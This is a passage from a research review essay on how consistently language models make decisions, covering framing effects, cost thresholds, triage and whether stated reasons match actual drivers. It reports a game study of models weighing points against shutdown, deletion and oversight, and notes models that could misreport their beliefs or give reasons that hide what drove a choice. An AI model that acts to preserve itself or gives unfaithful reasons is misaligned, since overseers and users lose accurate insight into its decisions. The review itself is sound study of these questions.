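The rankings could still be meaningful. A model could have steady preferences and properly ignore them while translating, since a good assistant should translate a text equally well whoever benefits. But the result shows that a fitted utility summarizes how a model answers one kind of question and may not predict its other behavior.

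Consistency is also harder when a model has to give numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems that ask a model how much a particular person would pay for various things. If the model estimates that someone would pay $80 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also estimate that the person would want $30 to swap the lamp for the chair. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. Estimating someone else's preferences may be harder for a model than stating its own, but an adviser has to do it. Tradeoffs also often depend on amounts, whereas a model can rank options as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike without a precise sense of how much either is worth.

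### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for tradeoffs more directly and found much less coherence. Models were told to maximize their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, which the researchers varied from 0 to 10: less computing power, the loss of recent capabilities, human oversight, a period of shutdown, or a chance of deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time instead.

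A model that weighs points against shutdown should choose 3 when the shutdown is short and stop once it is long enough. The researchers tested eight models in all six versions, which gave 48 combinations, and asked each question 50 times at every level. They found coherent preferences in only five combinations. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually gave up the points as the restriction on its capabilities grew. In the other four, the model switched abruptly. The researchers classified another 17 combinations as showing a weak tradeoff, and the remaining 26 showed no detectable tradeoff.

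The figure of five depends heavily on the definition of coherence. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in the same direction, or stay level, at every step from 0 to 10, so a single stray answer out of 50 could disqualify it. GPT-4o's choices changed by 90 percentage points over the range of capability restrictions, but the researchers still classified the tradeoff as weak. In 11 of the 17 weak combinations, the choices changed by more than 70 points. Mikaelson and colleagues describe their cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary.

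The 26 combinations with no tradeoff are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, account for 12 of them. A model that always chooses 3 is following its instructions exactly. It may give no weight to its own computing power, as many users would want.

There is good reason to doubt that the results carry over to ordinary advice. In the game, the model bears the consequences, whereas a user's decision affects the user. Developers may also have trained their models specifically on how to respond to shutdown and oversight, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that such training explains some of the patterns. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points as soon as there was any chance of deletion but essentially ignored every other threatened consequence, including shutdown. We can infer very little from this about how it would weigh a higher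 salary against a longer commute.

The method would work for salaries and commutes, though. A tester could lengthen the commute in steps and see whether the model ever changes its recommendation, and whether it then changes back for no reason.

### The same outcome as a gain or a loss

Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The first program could also be described by saying that 400 people will die. The facts are the same, but people tend to prefer the safe program when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this framing effect in 1981.

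*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on this problem and three like it, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each problem had a gain version and a loss version. In some runs, the model could first read up to two, three or four information cards of its choice, on matters such as cost, timing and side effects. The table shows the framing gap, which is how many percentage points more often a model chose the safe option in the gain version than in the loss version.

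| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, GPT-4.1 always chose the safe option when the problems were worded in terms of gains, but only 38% of the time when they were worded in terms of losses. Two people who brought it the same problem, one worded each way, would therefore get opposite answers at least 62% of the time.

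The researchers also gave the original four problems to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, the gap was 19 points, smaller than any model's gap without cards. The comparison is rough, because the students saw the two gain problems first and the loss problems were about different topics. The models were also not the strongest available in November 2026, and the researchers turned off Gemini's reasoning step. They cite another 2026 study in which such wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

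The gaps mostly shrank when models could read the cards, but this doesn't necessarily show that more information makes models more consistent, because most of the information counted against the gamble. With four cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 96% under loss wording. It may have weighed the new facts and correctly found that they favored safety, but a model that always played safe would have scored at least as well. Distinguishing the two would require cards that favored the gamble. A small framing effect is therefore not proof of good judgment. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make this point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

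Framing can also affect open-ended advice. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which seven models received high-stakes requests for advice that stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The framing changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and the models seldom reversed a recommendation outright.

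### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When following a rule conflicted with achieving better overall consequences, the models had a stronger omission bias, meaning that they favored doing nothing more often than the people did.

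A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that the models, except for GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Asked about a colleague who is falsifying expenses, a model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?", advising the person both to stay silent and to speak up. People did not show this pattern, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

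A preference for inaction is defensible, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model could apply that principle consistently. It becomes a failure to respond to the facts of the case only if the model still favors inaction when the harm from doing nothing is overwhelming. The bias toward "no" is not defensible, because it makes the model's advice depend on how the question is worded.

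Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. This seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when the labels did. The models and questions differed, but part of the explanation is probably that a utility averages over many comparisons. If a label changes the answer only in close calls, the overall ranking will barely change, but a person whose dilemma is a close call will still get a different answer.

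### Trendslop

Business strategy provides the clearest example of consistent advice that may ignore the facts of the case. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked models to take a side in seven common business tensions. These included whether a company should differentiate itself or sell a standard product as its competitors do, whether it should use technology to assist its workers or replace them, and whether it should favor the long term or the short term. The models mostly chose differentiation, assisting workers and the long term, even when the researchers varied the company.

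*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. The researchers expected advice based on the details of each situation to vary, but the models usually clustered around the same strategy. They often still did so when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for an analysis of the pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes declined to pick a side and recommended both.

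The researchers call this tendency "trendslop" and attribute it to the training text, where words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations and words such as "commoditization" do not. Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular. The pros-and-cons result is especially relevant because, if a model writes out the case for each side and then recommends what it would have recommended anyway, the list probably had little effect on its choice.

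One can object that these questions have no right answers, so the models cannot have made a mistake. Differentiation may be the better strategy for most companies. An experienced consultant who knew only a company's industry and size might also recommend it nearly every time, and we would call that good use of past experience. The forced choice is also a problem, since "both" is often sensible advice but the format treats it as a refusal.

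The objection has less force against tests of consistency. If a model recommends the safe program when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths, we can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing which program is better. The two questions are equivalent, so they should get the same answer.

The objection is partly right about tests of responsiveness. Unchanged advice is a mistake only if the facts changed enough to warrant different advice, and moving from a software company to a furniture company might not be enough. But if a company will run out of cash in six weeks and has to choose between a quick sale and a five-year research program, hardly any expert would recommend the research. A model that still favored the long term would be wrong, even though the general question of whether to favor the short or long term has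 no right answer. The trendslop results show that models have strong default preferences. To tell how far those defaults override the facts, we would need to know how many of the company descriptions should have reversed the advice.

### Kidneys and coin flips

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares models with a more concrete standard, the answers hundreds of people gave to the same choices in earlier studies. In some questions, the two patients competing for a kidney differed in a single trait, such as age or number of dependents. Other questions varied several traits at once to show how a model weighs one against another.

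Hadi Hosseini of Penn State, who led the study, said the models tended to fixate on a single factor, such as drinking, while people balanced several. The two DeepSeek models that always favored the younger patient did the same with age. The participants had no particular medical training, so a model could differ from them and be right, but a model that decides every case by one trait is not responding to the others.

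The researchers also sometimes offered the option of flipping a coin, which people often took but the models almost never did. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes a similar pattern in another study, in which leading models reported being conflicted about hard ethical choices but still chose decisively.

A model that allocates kidneys has to choose someone, but its decisiveness becomes a problem when many hospitals use the same model. If it slightly favors patients who don't drink, and acts on that preference in every close case, drinkers will lose every close case at all of those hospitals. The slight preference becomes an absolute rule in practice. Flipping a coin in close cases would avoid this, and so, to some extent, would relying on many doctors who disagree with each other.

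### One budget for two countries

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested whether models adapt a budget to the country it is for. Four models each divided Spain's social budget of $390 billion and Germany's of $1.2 trillion among 12 areas, such as pensions, health and housing, six times per country. The prompt described each country's main problems. Spain had youth unemployment of about 28%, an aging population and underfunded long-term care, while Germany was integrating more than two million refugees and paying for a change in its energy supply.

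On average, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each divided the German and Spanish budgets almost identically. Grok 4 gave migration 4.8% in Germany and 3.4% in Spain. Claude Sonnet 4 adapted the most, giving pensions 19.7% in Germany and 25.6% in Spain, and health 25.7% in Germany and 22.4% in Spain. One would expect a shift in that direction because the Spanish description emphasized long-term care and aging.

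The researchers also compared the models' budgets with what European countries spend. They report that the models gave pensions about 15% of the budget, compared with a real share of 40% to 45%, and gave housing more than four times its real share. They suggest that the models' budgets reflect public debate, where housing gets much more attention than pensions.

The comparison with real spending is less reliable than the comparison between countries. Governments spend so much on pensions largely because of promises they made decades ago, so a model could reasonably divide a budget differently. The categories do not quite match either. At the midpoints of the researchers' ranges, the real shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94%, leaving little room for education, justice and the environment, which the models also had to fund. The similarity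 between the two countries' budgets is also less surprising because the researchers describe the structure of European social spending as fairly consistent from country to country.

A plainer fault is inconsistency across repeated runs. DeepSeek's average budgets barely differed between Spain and Germany, but its individual budgets for Spain gave health anywhere from 7% to 24% in response to the same prompt. That range is wider than the difference between any two countries in any of the four models' average budgets.

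## Whether models combine probabilities and stakes correctly

Some decisions have a correct answer once we know how likely an event is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Researchers can use these decisions to check whether a model weighs the options correctly as well as consistently. They can't check correctness with a question like whether a company should favor the long term, because nobody can answer it in general.

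### The threshold rule

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a college deciding whether to offer academic support to a 27-year-old student who has failed all nine courses so far. The college wastes 100 if it supports a student who would have stayed anyway, and loses 1,000 if it offers no support and the student drops out.

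Let *p* be the probability that the student will drop out, c<sub>FP</sub> the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive), and c<sub>FN</sub> the cost of failing to act (a false negative). Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*) × c<sub>FP</sub> on average. Holding back is a mistake with probability *p*, so it costs *p* × c<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × c<sub>FP</sub> < *p* × c<sub>FN</sub>,

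which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than

*p*\* = c<sub>FP</sub> / (c<sub>FP</sub> + c<sub>FN</sub>).

For the student, the threshold *p*\* is 100/1,100, or about 0.091. The college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is more than 1 in 11, even though a student just above that threshold will probably stay. The table shows the average costs when the chance is 0.3, first with the original costs and then with the two costs swapped.

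| Cost of needless support | Cost of a missed dropout | Threshold | Average cost of acting | Average cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.091 | 70 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.909 | 700 | 30 |

The student's prospects are the same in both rows, but the college should act in the first and hold back in the second.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two mistakes, so losses of 1 and 10 give the same threshold as losses of 100 and 1,000. Each loss is the difference in utility between the mistaken action and the best action in the same situation. In the first version of the umbrella example, either mistake lost 5 units of utility, so the threshold was one half.

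### Three ways to go wrong

A model can make at least three mistakes with this rule. One is belief distortion, in which the model changes its probability estimate when only the stakes have changed. The chance that a student will drop out doesn't depend on the price of support. If a model raises its estimate because a dropout would be expensive, and then also uses a low threshold for the same reason, it counts the expense twice.

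Another error is belief-action mismatch, in which the model's action contradicts the probability it has stated. For example, it might put the chance of a dropout at 0.3 but hold back, even though the threshold for acting is 0.091. The model can also make a decision when the prompt omits one of the costs, which leaves no threshold to apply.

Checking only the final choice would not show which of these mistakes a model made. It could also miss them, because a distorted probability often falls on the same side of the threshold as the original and so leads to the same choice.

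### Small models and their own probabilities

To tell the mistakes apart, Yamin and colleagues wrote 200 short case descriptions based on 20 public datasets, in fields such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure. They first asked each model only for the probability of the event, and averaged five answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same description and a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and an action.

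The experiment used five pairs of costs and presented each decision in eight ways, such as asking the model whether to intervene, buy insurance, place a bet, or take a guaranteed payment instead of one that depended on the event. The prompts never mentioned the threshold. With each decision repeated once, there were 16,000 prompts.

The six models, three sizes of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, were all small, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. An organization might use such models because its data has to stay on its own computers or because larger models cost too much. The results are weak evidence about the leading assistants.

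When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Choosing by coin toss would produce a contradiction half the time. The larger models did hardly any better than the smaller ones. When asked to reason in writing first, three of the models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of cases, but the rate stayed much higher for the other three.

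Adding costs also shifted the probabilities that models stated, by 16 to 24 percentage points for direct answers after allowing for ordinary variation between repeated answers. Written reasoning did not reliably prevent this shift.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a fairly small set of examples. In each example, the right response kept the model's own original probability and chose the action the rule implied. The examples never used the real outcomes, so the training could make a model more coherent without making it better at predicting who drops out. One version of each model learned to answer directly, and another learned to write out the calculation.

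To test whether the models had learned the rule or just the formats, the researchers left five datasets out of training entirely and left two of the eight framings out of each training run.

Fine-tuning for direct answers reduced contradictions in all six models, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. In five models, the error rate on new subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and in the sixth it was lower. The models did worse on new framings, still contradicting themselves in 16% to 43% of cases when training had included nothing with a similar structure (for example, no bets or trades of any kind).

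The six versions that wrote out the calculation were the most coherent overall. On familiar framings, three of them misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases. But on framings with an entirely new structure, three of the six did worse than the same models had before fine-tuning, when they were only asked to reason in writing.

Stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning for direct answers cut the shift to between 2 and 12 points. New framings increased the shift by at most 2 points, but new subjects made it two to three times as large.

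The models seem to have learned the rule together with particular ways of describing costs. Someone who fully understood the rule would also recognize it in an unfamiliar insurance contract. An organization that fine-tunes a small model in this way should therefore test it on the wording its users will use.

### When nobody states the cost

Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from half of the cases and replaced each with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as a statement that the intervention takes 45 minutes. The right response was to give a probability, name each missing cost and make no decision.

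Before fine-tuning, models that answered directly were right about what, if anything, was missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%, so these models must have mislabeled some complete cases too. Written reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none scored above 87%. After fine-tuning for direct answers, the smallest Gemma model scored 85% and the others at least 93%.

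These fine-tuned models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases that included both. Dividing the work between two models gave better results. One checked whether both costs were present and passed complete cases to the other, which had been trained only to decide. For five of the six models, this combination gave the right response in 88% to 99% of cases.

Declining to decide when a cost is missing is safer than inventing one, but a conditional answer can be more helpful. If a student has a 0.3 chance of dropping out and a dropout costs 1,000, withholding support costs 300 on average. Support has a 0.7 chance of being needless, so it is worth offering unless needless support costs more than about 430. An adviser could tell the college this and let it judge whether needless support is likely to cost that much. The test has no category for conditional answers.

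### Stronger models

Framing seems to affect stronger models less. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models decisions about kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They stated the same threshold for acting in three ways: as a probability, as penalties for the two kinds of error and as the odds of a bet. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to acting at the instructed threshold, and its decisions changed little with the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. That could be a reasonable dislike of risk, but the models weren't told to avoid risk.

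Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested larger models without telling them how bad each outcome would be. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each.

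Without costs, we can't calculate which action is right. But two conditions should hold for a reasonably rational decision maker whatever the costs are:

- The action should reveal nothing about the outcome beyond the stated belief. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only ten of them. If those ten turn out to be ill more often than the other 90, the model's choices drew on information that its stated probability left out.
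- Choices should move with belief. As the stated probability rises, the model should shift toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. A model that picked both its probabilities and its actions at random would meet the first condition, but it would fail this one.

All four models failed the first test on all four tasks. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained a program to predict who was ill from the stated probability alone, then trained it again with the model's action added. Adding the action reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the others. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error for the average reduction included zero.

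The models did better on the second test. Choices moved steadily with belief in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly moved the wrong way in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. In the other six, the researchers could not rule out that choices stayed level over part of the range.

These tests are limited to what a model writes. A model that passes both has chosen as some rational decision maker with its stated beliefs might have on those cases, but it may have reached its choices in another way. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated model could also pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. The tests also accept any weighting of the possible errors, so a model that treated missed heart disease as trivial could pass.

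Some apparent contradictions between a belief and an action may arise because the model was asked about each in a separate conversation and reached a different estimate the second time. Smolin and Wilder asked two models to reason about the same case several times, and then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had written.

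### Inferring the costs from the choices

The threshold rule can also be used to infer from a model's decisions how it weighs different errors. If a model diagnoses heart disease whenever its stated probability is above 0.2, it is acting as though a missed case were four times as bad as a needless diagnosis. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method to infer the weights implied by the same four models' diagnoses, including the weight on deferring. They also asked the models which weights they would use.

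The table shows how often each model made the decision that its costs and stated probabilities implied. In the last column, the prompt included the probability the model had given in an earlier conversation.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the prompt included its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
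| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The models described their own priorities poorly. They generally reported a larger gap between the penalties for a missed illness and a needless diagnosis than their choices implied. The inferred penalties had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions. In some tasks the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match by setting the penalty for deferring close to zero.

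The last column is encouraging because it shows that GPT-5 can apply a consistent rule when given a probability. But including the probability also changed the inferred stakes. The models deferred less, as though deferring had become worse. Repeating a model's own estimate gives it no new information about how bad a missed illness is, so a model that kept beliefs and stakes separate would not respond this way.

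Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, though often by too little or too much. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Emergency triage

In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, failed to send patients to an emergency department in more than half of the emergencies they tested. It told some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two. These errors could come from a lack of medical knowledge or from giving too little weight to the harm of missing an emergency.

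In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to try to separate the two explanations. Their main analysis included 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients.

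The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. Like the others, it was good at telling which patients were at greater risk. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, these models assign the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

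Much of the problem was therefore probably in how the model turned its estimates into decisions. But lowering the referral threshold alone should also have added some needless referrals. ChatGPT Health had also caught fewer emergencies than decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of needless referrals. It seems to have had the wrong priorities and applied them inconsistently.

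The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because that version is no longer available and its instructions are not public. Each case appeared in 16 variants that differed in details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies amount to about four distinct cases. A larger analysis, which defined emergencies more broadly and included 640 of them, gave similar results, though the models ranked patients somewhat less accurately.

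Without instructions about costs, the models' implied priorities varied with the model and the amount of reasoning, so a hospital that doesn't specify costs gets whatever tradeoff its model makes. Stating the costs helps, but some models follow them better than others. The cost ratios tested ranged from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on followed them closely over most of that range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded when they had little or no reasoning.

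### Bets and penalties

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found large mismatches between seven older models' stated confidence and their bets. They asked each model for its confidence on 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it when the market's probability is 45%, and against it when the market's probability is 75%.

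At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence implied, and the GPT models usually bet on the wrong side. However, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could both bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%.

Some of the mismatches are better explained by the model making a fresh estimate in the second prompt than by it revising its first estimate toward the market's. Revising would be reasonable, since a market contains information, but moving partway to the market's probability doesn't change which side of the bet is better, and adopting that probability leaves no reason to bet. Whatever the cause, someone who relied on the model's stated confidence would often have predicted its bet wrongly.

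Pal and colleagues found a weaker mismatch between confidence and action with trivia questions. The models could use a search tool that always returned the right answer, and the prompt told them to use it only if they were unsure. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate. Across all the experiments, models with more accurate confidence were barely more likely to act on it.

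In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, and abstaining earned nothing. By the same threshold rule, a model that would lose 10 points for a wrong answer should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, confident.

The researchers raised the penalty as high as 100. The ten models' stated confidence hardly changed, so the stakes did not distort their beliefs. But the models almost never abstained, even when explicitly told to use their confidence to decide. When the researchers applied the rule for them, using the models' stated confidence, all ten scored better on a set of very hard questions. *UtilityBench* (2026) reports a related weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which answers more often than other models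 and is hurt more by this when errors carry a high penalty.

In the triage study, by contrast, capable models did respond to the stated stakes. The two studies tested mostly different models, but the kind of choice probably mattered too. Sending a patient to hospital is one of several possible answers, whereas abstaining means giving no answer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer.

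### Coherent decisions based on wrong beliefs

A model can avoid all three mistakes and still decide badly if its probability is wrong. Suppose the student's true chance of dropping out is 0.3, but the model estimates 0.05. By that estimate, the expected loss is 95 for support and 50 for holding back, so the model holds back. Its probability is stable, its action follows from that probability, and it uses the correct losses. But at the true probability, the expected loss is 70 for support and 300 for holding back.

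*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a constant error in the probability has the same effect as using the wrong threshold. If a model with a threshold of 0.091 underestimates every student's risk by 0.05, it will act only when the true risk is above 0.141. Larger errors lead to higher average losses.

Even when Wang and colleagues applied the rule perfectly to the models' stated confidence, all ten models averaged below zero on the hard questions at penalties of 10 or more, which is worse than if they had never answered. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, was 91% confident on average but got very few questions right. Models also misjudge their abilities on longer tasks. All those tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* were overconfident about whether they would succeed, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance.

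A model's beliefs can also contradict each other even if each decision fits the belief behind it. Suppose a model has the share of patients in each of two age groups and gives a probability of illness for each group. Its probability for a patient of unknown age should then be the average of those two probabilities, weighted by the shares. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' probabilities often failed this test, and that models which did well on the two decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

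Most of the triage models also gave inaccurate probabilities, although they ranked patients well. Yamin and colleagues suggest a remedy that relies only on the ranking. A hospital's clinicians would review a sample of local cases and decide how many needless referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. The hospital could then find the cutoff for the model's probabilities that would have caused the least total harm in those cases, with the two errors weighted accordingly. If a model consistently gives 10% when the real risk is 30%, the cutoff will be lower. The hospital would have to repeat the process from time to time, because the cutoff stops working if the relationship between the model's probabilities and the real risks changes.

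## Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones behind its choice

Most people who ask a model for advice can't check it against hundreds of past cases, as a hospital could. They judge the advice by the reasons the model gives, which may have had little to do with its choice.

The consideration a model cites as deciding its choice (its stated reason) can differ from the one that best explains its choices over many cases (the driver), even when everything the model writes is true. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion.

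A single reversal could be chance, but across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The debts were real and relevant, but both applications had them, so they can't explain why the decisions differed. To find out whether a consideration mattered, someone has to change only that consideration and see whether the choice changes.

### Recovering the driver from past choices

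Freedman and Toni looked for what drove a model's choices in 500 simple problems, each a choice between two options with four attributes rated low, medium or high. In the version about drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the drug that would do most for patients over five years. Other versions were about public policies and software. They varied the order of the attributes and options and asked each question three times. The model replied with a letter and the attribute it listed as most important, such as "A. Safety."

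They used 400 of the problems to fit a formula to each model's choices. It counts low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, takes the difference between the options on each attribute, and multiplies it by that attribute's weight. The result is the attribute's contribution. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the option the formula favors. Here is an example with invented weights:

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to A |
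|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adherence | high | low | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Safety | low | medium | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Durability | medium | medium | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.3. If the model has no general preference for the first option, the probability that it chooses A is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1.3</sup>), or about 79%. Efficacy is the driver, so if the model answers "A. Adherence.", its stated reason is a real advantage of A, but not the main one. If we rate both drugs medium for adherence, the total falls to 0.5, and the model still probably chooses A. If we instead rate both medium for efficacy, the total falls to −0.2, and B becomes slightly more likely than A.

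The overall results mentioned earlier come from the other 100 problems, where 80.4% of choices were predicted correctly and 61.0% of named attributes matched the driver. A formula that weighted every attribute equally predicted only 69.2% of choices, so the models favored some attributes over others. The table shows each model's results, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Choices predicted, without / with reasoning | Named attribute matched driver, without / with reasoning |
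|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% / 86% | 70% / 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% / 80% | 48% / 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% / 82% | 60% / 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% / 65% | 56% / 44% |

In three of the four model families, models that reasoned before answering more often named the attribute that drove their choice. Without reasoning, a model wrote the letter of its chosen option before it named an attribute, so naming the attribute came too late to guide the choice.

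When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border, the models named it at most 0.3% of the time, so they were not naming attributes at random. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because someone who had never seen the model's choices wouldn't name the label's border either.

### Close calls and reconstructed drivers

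The models' choices follow a pattern that carries over to new problems, so the models seem to have real priorities. Whether we should conclude that they describe those priorities poorly depends on how far we trust the account of what drives their choices, which is itself inferred.

The 61.0% figure depends partly on how the researchers calculated it. The driver always supports the option the formula predicted, and in about 20% of cases the model chose the other option. A model that gave a sensible reason for its actual choice could not match the driver in those cases. Without them, the match rate could be as high as 76%. The same problem probably explains part of Ministral's low score with reasoning, because the formula predicted its choices least well.

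However, a model could fairly easily name the driver by luck. If the three ratings were equally common, the chosen option was usually better on only one or two of the four attributes. A model that named one of those advantages at random would therefore be right more than half the time.

Another problem is that two factors can contribute almost equally to a choice. If adherence had a weight of 0.7 in the example, it would contribute 1.4 and efficacy 1.5, and it would make little sense to call only one of them the reason. Freedman and Toni checked this using drivers for the option each model actually chose. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the model's stated reason differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

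Removing attributes from the problem gives the best evidence that the remaining mismatches are real. In tests of three small models without reasoning, the researchers found 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one the formula identified as driving its choice. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore better than the models at identifying what mattered, although the stated reasons were often partly right.

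### Teaching a model weights and asking for them back

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by setting how much weight a model gives each attribute of a choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew each character's weights at random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

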